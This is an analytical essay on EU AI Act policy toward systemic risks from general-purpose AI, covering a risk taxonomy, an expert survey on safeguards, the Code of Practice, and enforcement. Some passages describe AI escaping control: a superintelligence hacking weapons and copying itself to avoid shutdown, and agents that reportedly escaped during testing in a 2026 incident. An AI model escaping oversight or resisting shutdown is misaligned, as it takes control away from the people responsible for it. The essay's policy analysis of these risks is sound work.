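Uuk and seven co-authors published their taxonomy in November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force. To find out how academics describe systemic risks from AI, they tried two searches on samples from Web of Science, Scopus and "MyHein" (apparently the legal database HeinOnline). The first search was for words such as "systemic" and "risk" in any combination, and 13.4% of its results seemed relevant from their titles. The second was for set phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm", and 24.8% of its results seemed relevant.

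The team used the second search, which found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently read every title and abstract and kept 112. A closer check left 86, from which the team drew 13 categories of risk. The last column of the table compares these categories with Recital 110.

| Category | What it covers | Named in Recital 110? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI acting against human interests | Yes |
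| Democracy | Erosion of democratic processes and trust in institutions | Yes |
| Discrimination | Large-scale bias and inequality | Yes |
| Economy | Job losses, wealth inequality, financial instability | Partly |
| Environment | Climate change and pollution | No |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of rights and freedoms | Yes |
| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight | No |
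| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and AI that can suffer | No |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and knowledge | Yes |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures and relationships | No |
| Power | Concentration of military, economic or political power | No |
| Security | Cyber warfare, arms races, geopolitical instability | Partly |
| Warfare | More effective, or more failure-prone, weapons of mass destruction | Yes |

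The five categories that the recital omits could still count as systemic, because its list is not exhaustive. The taxonomy also has no category for public health or safety, which Article 3 names first. These appear mainly in the paper's separate list of 50 sources of systemic risk, which are factors that cause or contribute to a harm.

Uuk and colleagues give the sources in alphabetical order and say that they are of many kinds. Sorted roughly, they include:

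- **Data:** incomplete or biased training data.
- **Abilities and weaknesses of models:** the ability to persuade people or modify pathogens, but also a tendency to produce false information.
- **Human habits:** excessive trust in a machine's answers, and heavy reliance on AI in healthcare or finance.
- **Business and politics:** development races, winner-take-all markets, and competition between states.
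- **Difficulties with harm itself:** damage that builds up too slowly for anyone to notice, or that nobody can trace to a cause.
- **Limits of governance:** technology that develops faster than the law.

Some of the 50 sources overlap. "Ability to persuade" and "widespread use of persuasion tools" are nearly the same, and two other entries concern the difficulty of deciding who or what caused a harm. Despite its name, the entry on limits in models' "generative accuracy" is about convincing deepfakes. Governance is on both lists, since regulatory failure is a category of risk and "rapid development outpacing regulation" is a source. It can reasonably be both, but someone counting risks might count the same problem twice.

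### A biased model used by many lenders

Suppose twenty banks screen loan applications with products built on the same general-purpose model, and the model underrates applicants from a particular ethnic group. If only one bank made this mistake, a good applicant could go to another, but all twenty make it.

Several of the paper's sources of risk contribute to this outcome. Biased training data produces the error, and "algorithmic monoculture", the dominance of a few models, spreads it to all twenty banks. Loan officers trust the score too much. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and if someone does find the pattern, the banks and the model's provider can blame each other. The harms fall under discrimination, fundamental rights and the economy, the last because the group has less access to credit.

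The taxonomy includes all these terms but doesn't link its 50 sources to its 13 risks, so a provider would have to work out that monoculture turns a bank's error into a systemic one. A regulator needs these links most, because they show where to intervene. Cleaner data would reduce the original error, while a wider choice of models would limit how far it spreads.

It is harder to say whether the case meets the legal definition. The bias spreads through the value chain and affects the credit market, but a much older model could be just as biased. Hacker and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether bias grows with a model's size. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic, partly because businesses use the most advanced models so widely. This is plausible, but the risk is then specific to a model's popularity more than to its capabilities.

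### Limits and critics of the concept

Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy a first version, based on a rapid review, and promise more thorough coding of the documents and further revisions. Many of the 86 documents were not peer reviewed. The researchers also chose their search phrases after a brief, unstructured look at the literature. A search for "existential risk" is bound to find papers about losing control of AI, but it will miss a study of biased lending that uses none of the phrases. The taxonomy therefore can't show which risks academics consider most important.

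The paper also takes no position on which risks are plausible or severe, which is reasonable for a survey of the literature. It then goes beyond description by saying that providers should bear responsibility for potential costs to society. That may be right, but it does not follow from a list of what other people have written.

Samuel Carey of Stockholm University uses the taxonomy in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). He calls its 13 categories potential "causes" of systemic risk, although they are the risks and the 50 sources are the causes. The mistake is understandable because the lists overlap so much.

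Carey argues that the Act's notion of systemic risk creates more uncertainty than it resolves. High-impact capabilities are whatever the best models can do at the time, so the definition changes as models improve and gives providers little guidance in advance. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice that AI companies helped to draft, and Carey expects these companies to favour risks they can measure. The extra duties also apply to models, while people encounter the harm in finished products, many of which are subject to few duties.

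He compares the problem to EU fishing rules that required nets to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching only the large ones damaged the stock's genetics. The rules were based on a scientific view that didn't last, and the science of AI risk is much less settled than fisheries science.

The concept of systemic risk has more content than Carey claims. Recital 110 lists many concrete harms, and courts and regulators often have to work out what open-ended legal terms mean. The complaint about who decides is stronger, although over a thousand participants, including academics and civil-society groups, took part in work on the Code.

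The taxonomy partly answers this critique because it gives regulators a list of candidate harms that was not written by companies and includes several that are hard to measure. But regulators cannot use it to decide when a harm becomes systemic, and it broadens the concept further by including animal welfare and AI suffering.

Hacker and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the taxonomy, offer something closer to a test. They consider whether a harm is large in scale, damages groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual losses, is irreversible, and spreads through complex connections. The harm in the twenty-bank example meets all four criteria, while a single unfair refusal at one bank does not. The criteria still need thresholds, but they would let an official explain why one case counts as systemic and another doesn't.

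### Extinction and other extreme risks

Uuk told The Creative Process that the harms FLI works on run from extreme risks "all the way to existential or extinction risk", and he also mentioned mass surveillance. He gave no probability for extinction in the published interview and talked at greater length about familiar problems. He worried about teenagers' mental health, about technology that takes people's attention without improving their lives, and about what ChatGPT does to students' curiosity.

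The Act has no separate category for extinction, but its definition of systemic risk could cover it. Because risk combines probability with severity, even an unlikely catastrophe could qualify if it was reasonably foreseeable. Recital 110 mentions failures of control and models that replicate themselves. People disagree about whether such failures could foreseeably lead to extinction.

In the philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue against three objections that are common in the media. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, and describe two ways AI could cause it. People could misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by creating a pathogen, or a system much more intelligent than humans could pursue goals that conflict with theirs.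 Uuk has an interest in the outcome, since FLI campaigns on these risks. Rebutting three objections doesn't show that extinction is likely. The case that it is likely rests on assumptions that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine in their literature review, *AI going rogue?*

#### The distraction argument

This argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
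2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion is that it does distract. Swoboda and colleagues mostly dispute the first premise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. Against the second premise, they cite a blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had grown or held steady.

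They concede that some trade-offs exist, and a critic could give these more weight. Attention to every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT's release, so steady or rising interest in present harms doesn't show how much interest there would have been without the talk of extinction. Grunewald's evidence counts against a collapse in attention, but it doesn't rule out a smaller diversion of money and researchers, which critics of the KU Leuven lab complained about.

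#### The argument from human frailty

Human frailty here means ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, bias, ignorance and greed. The argument runs:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, they can reduce it in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
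5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

The conclusion is that there is little such need. Swoboda and colleagues find the fifth premise unconvincing, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt the first, because researchers working separately could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. A defender could call their lack of coordination a frailty too, but then every harm from technology would come from frailty and the premise would be uninformative. They add that humans may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and may get only one chance with a superintelligent system.

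These objections don't defeat a more modest version of the argument, that takeover scenarios deserve some research but the next million euros would do more good if spent on security, staff training or inspections, which help in many scenarios. To answer this version, Swoboda and colleagues would need examples of takeover research that changed which precautions people chose.

#### The checkpoints argument

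The psychologist Steven Pinker put this argument most briefly when he said of a doomsday computer, "don't build one." The paper reconstructs the argument with three premises. First, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints. Second, for it to pass them, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Third, people can intervene at any checkpoint. The conclusion is that humans can prevent the threat.

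Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and copy itself to other computers before anyone switched it off. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. They are pessimistic about cooperation because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that FLI called for in a 2023 open letter.

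The reply about later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. A dangerous but less capable system might fail to get past those checkpoints, and could give people a warning. The evidence about the pause is also weaker than it looks, because the argument concludes only that humans *can* prevent the threat. Companies that ignored a voluntary request showed they were unwilling to stop, and governments can deal with that by making rules compulsory.

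## Which safeguards to require and how to enforce them

In August 2024, Uuk and five co-authors asked experts what compulsory rules should contain. They published the survey that November, while a group of specialists was drafting the Code of Practice.

### The expert survey

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) collected possible safeguards from the literature and tested a list of 37 on 15 conference attendees in California. They revised the list to 27 measures and invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to take a survey on them. Seventy-six completed it.

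Respondents used a five-point scale to rate whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Uuk and colleagues recommended the eight measures that did well on both questions. The last column shows the lowest and highest shares, across the four risks, of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed.

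| Measure | What it involves | Agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Telling governments and others about harm, near misses and security threats | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | Checking for dangerous abilities and likely misuse | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before release | Letting outsiders test the model and judge its safety | 62–87% |
| External assessment of testing | Having outsiders check how the company tests for dangerous abilities | 63–83% |
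| Whistleblower protection | Letting staff raise concerns without retaliation | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused governance | Board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal auditors | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | Stopping work when a model crosses a line set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Input and output filtering | Monitoring for dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

Incident reporting had the highest ratings overall, but audits were popular in the combinations respondents chose, and almost two-thirds put them in their top ten. Opinions of filtering varied widely. The comments suggest this is because a filter can look for malware or the genome of a virus, but it is hard to specify which answers harm a democracy.

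### Ratings under ideal conditions

Survey respondents were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This makes the measures easier to compare, but it excludes many of the reasons safeguards fail from the ratings. For example, several respondents doubted that a company would stop development after crossing a threshold while its competitors carried on, but they had to ignore that doubt in their ratings.

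Some measures also depend on these conditions more than others. A filter can work even if the regulator is weak, while an audit by a firm that the company chose and paid could become a formality. The measures might therefore rank differently in practice. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overestimate the measures' effects. They also note that it did not weigh costs, and that someone who rated a measure effective did not necessarily want it adopted.

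The figures on feasibility are weaker still. The paper reports that 98% of experts thought third-party audits were technically feasible, but this seems to count everyone who didn't tick "not feasible", including those who ticked "I don't know". Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and their views were more mixed. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents noted that auditors have no standard methods for many risks.

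Six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of academics and non-profit staff, who may worry more about AI and know less about running these measures inside a company. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it.

The paper's table appears to contain a mistake. It describes both "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" as telling a regulator how the company makes high-stakes decisions, but a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The appendix doesn't reprint the descriptions that respondents saw, but they probably saw different wording, because their comments on safety cases mention an exception for "proprietary information" that is missing from the table. Neither measure is among the eight, so the mistake doesn't affect the recommendations.

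In their May 2025 article, Uuk and Tamkivi cited the 62–87% agreement on audits as "strong expert consensus". They named the institutions behind the survey, including FLI, but did not mention its assumptions or that Uuk had led it. "Strong" is generous, since for at least one risk 38% of respondents did not agree. They also wrote that outside tests guard against loss of control, which was not one of the four risks in the survey. The survey is decent evidence that specialists think outside scrutiny is worthwhile, but it cannot show how much audits would reduce risk.

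### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it contains little detail on how to do this. The Code of Practice supplies that detail. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments. FLI took part as a stakeholder.

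Uuk's clearest public demand was for independent testing. The first draft of the Code of Practice included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. By March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and no performance indicators. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, but the lower number alone doesn't show that the drafters weakened it, because they could have merged commitments.

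The Code's final text resembles many of the survey's recommendations, but some of the same people were involved in both. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the Code, had answered the survey, and another vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had reviewed the paper. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's authors, also worked on the Code, although the paper says the two roles were unrelated. Many of the measures were also already in companies' voluntary commitments. The resemblance therefore does not independently confirm the survey or show that it influenced the Code.

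### The eight measures in the final Code

The drafters kept three of the measures largely intact:

- **Risk assessment before release.** Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must identify and analyse a model's systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.
- **Incident reporting.** A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Near misses feed into the company's own assessments.
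- **Governance.** The company must make particular people responsible for managing systemic risk, with oversight by senior managers where appropriate. It has more freedom over the structure than the survey's list of committees and officers implied.

Four others are weaker in the Code than in the survey:

- **Third-party audits.** The Code requires independent evaluators, as Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes, but with exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.
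- **Risk thresholds.** In the survey, a third party drew the line. Under the Code, each company sets its own risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk, then justifies them to the AI Office.
- **Whistleblower protection.** The Code relies heavily on existing law, which the drafters themselves considered limited. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.
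- **Filtering.** This is one safeguard that a company can choose, which seems reasonable for a measure that suits some risks much better than others.

The eighth measure, an external assessment of how the company tests its models, is not a separate duty. Outside evaluators test the model itself, and the AI Office receives a report on the company's own tests.

The change to thresholds matters most because a company under commercial pressure could set its limit just above what its next model can do. The AI Office can read the framework and object, but it would have to argue against a standard the company wrote.

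The Code also narrows the list of harms. Companies must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These correspond fairly well to four of the taxonomy's 13 categories (control, information, security and warfare) and partly to a fifth, democracy. The other eight, including discrimination, the economy and concentration of power, are not on the compulsory list. A company must still consider other types of risk, but it decides which are systemic for its model. A short list makes testing more practical, but discrimination, one of the survey's four risks, could get much less attention than the researchers who ran the survey expected.

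Civil-society groups objected to the industry's influence on the text. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) wrote that the drafters had "substantially weakened" it. They also complained that there were workshops only for model providers and no equivalent for civil society, though they found the provider workshops understandable because the companies would have to implement the rules. The complaint is fair, since companies know best which tests are practical but also gain most from easier ones.

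More than twenty companies signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused because it thought Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### The dispute over delay

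The Code was due by May 2025 but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. A week earlier, 46 chief executives of European companies had written a letter asking for a two-year pause in those duties and the high-risk rules. In another letter, 33 start-up founders and investors called the Code "incomplete" and said companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 4 July, a Commission spokesperson refused any delay, according to Prighter's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2025).

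Laura Caroli, a former adviser in the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, joined Uuk in arguing against a pause. They made four main points:

1. The duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which companies had known about for more than a year. The Code only helps companies comply.
2. Only a handful of companies face the strictest rules, and many had already published safety frameworks of their own.
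3. The Commission could not impose fines for another year and would first talk to companies that fell short.
4. A delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time.

The first point is weaker than it looks because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify which tests are enough. The Code was meant to settle that. The founders had good reason to complain about 23 days' notice, and Caroli and Uuk were unfair to call some of the industry's messaging "propaganda". But their third point largely answers the complaint about notice, because companies had almost 13 months between the Code's publication and the first possible fine. Even Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the letter asking for a pause, signed the Code.

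The broader dispute is about whether the Act holds Europe back. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) argues that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, led to fewer new apps and fewer venture capital deals, and predicts that the AI Act will be even more complex. Uuk and Tamkivi blame paperwork instead. They note that founding a company in Estonia takes about €200 and ten minutes online, while in Belgium the notary alone costs over €1,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the main obstacles are underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure.

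Uuk and Tamkivi have the better argument about the Code's safety chapter. The GDPR is a good warning about rules that apply to nearly every business, but this chapter applies to very few (its drafters assumed 5 to 15 providers). Uuk and Tamkivi go too far, though, in calling it "ludicrous" to say that outside tests would be unworkable, since money isn't the only difficulty. They compare AI testing to clinical trials, but drug regulators have decades of experience deciding what a trial must measure, and auditors of AI models don't yet have comparable standards.

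The case for delay was stronger for the high-risk rules, which affect far more companies. In *EU red tape is killing Europe's AI boom, but it's fixable*, Technology Industries of Finland speaks for manufacturers that already follow strict product rules and asks lawmakers to remove duplication without lowering standards.

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027. It also gave governments another year, until August 2027, to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. So Uuk's side won on general-purpose models, while industry got much of what it wanted on high-risk systems. This division was sensible, but job applicants have to wait longer for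 protection from unfair screening tools.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and take models off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

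Two weeks before the enforcement powers began, Uuk (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Act's success would depend on institutional capacity and on the "political willingness to enforce difficult decisions". Both were in doubt. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its safety team. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the safety team. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. Enforcement is also politically difficult because the biggest providers are American. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

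Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission before August to urge it to use its powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

According to issue 103 of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, the AI Office said that technical dialogues with companies would remain its main tool and that it would use formal powers where those dialogues were not enough. This approach suits rules that nobody has enforced before, but people outside the talks cannot easily tell whether the Office is holding dialogues or doing nothing.

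Uuk told Jahangir in October that the office had sent companies formal requests for information about their safety practices about three weeks after 2 August. He said that, according to the news service MLex, these companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Requests for information are a modest start, but they can produce the evidence needed for a fine.

Much of Uuk's first answer in that interview summarised politicians' views. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considered the Act ready for loss-of-control incidents. Voss, the German MEP, thought companies were not doing enough to prevent them. Uuk's own main judgement in that answer was that the new enforcement powers were a "key milestone".

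His own recommendations are clearer in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, which he wrote with Eliška Andrš in November 2026. It concerns the Commission's procedures for enforcing the Act against AI systems, not general-purpose models. Uuk and Andrš broadly support the draft's rules on access to the case file and on limitation periods. They ask for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. The first request resembles the survey's recommendation on whistleblowers. Such protection matters because an understaffed regulator depends on insiders and outside researchers to tell it where to look.

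### Agents and liability

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 showed a weakness in safeguards that focus on a model's release. The agents escaped during testing, so an audit just before release could have come too late. Uuk and colleagues' initial list of measures included containing dangerous models and treating internal use like external release, but neither was among the 27 that experts rated. The Code covers the period before release better because it requires lighter checks throughout a model's life, including during development. By October, the Commission was looking into reported incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and scientific advisers wanted closer oversight of models that companies use internally.

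Fines under the Act don't compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to claim damages, but later withdrew it. After the summer's incidents, several MEPs, including Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Brando Benifei, publicly argued that the law had gaps. Uuk summarised their position as being that neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiments cause harm.

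Liability would complement the Code because it could cover harm during testing, whether or not the model went on sale, and would give companies a reason to be careful even when the AI Office was too busy to check. Some respondents to the 2024 survey suggested liability when asked what was missing from the list.

Liability would not be enough for the worst risks, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Even in smaller cases, a victim may struggle to show whether the model's developer, the business that built the agent or the person who instructed it was at fault. New liability rules would need to specify who must prove what, and whether a company could use compliance with the Code as a defence.
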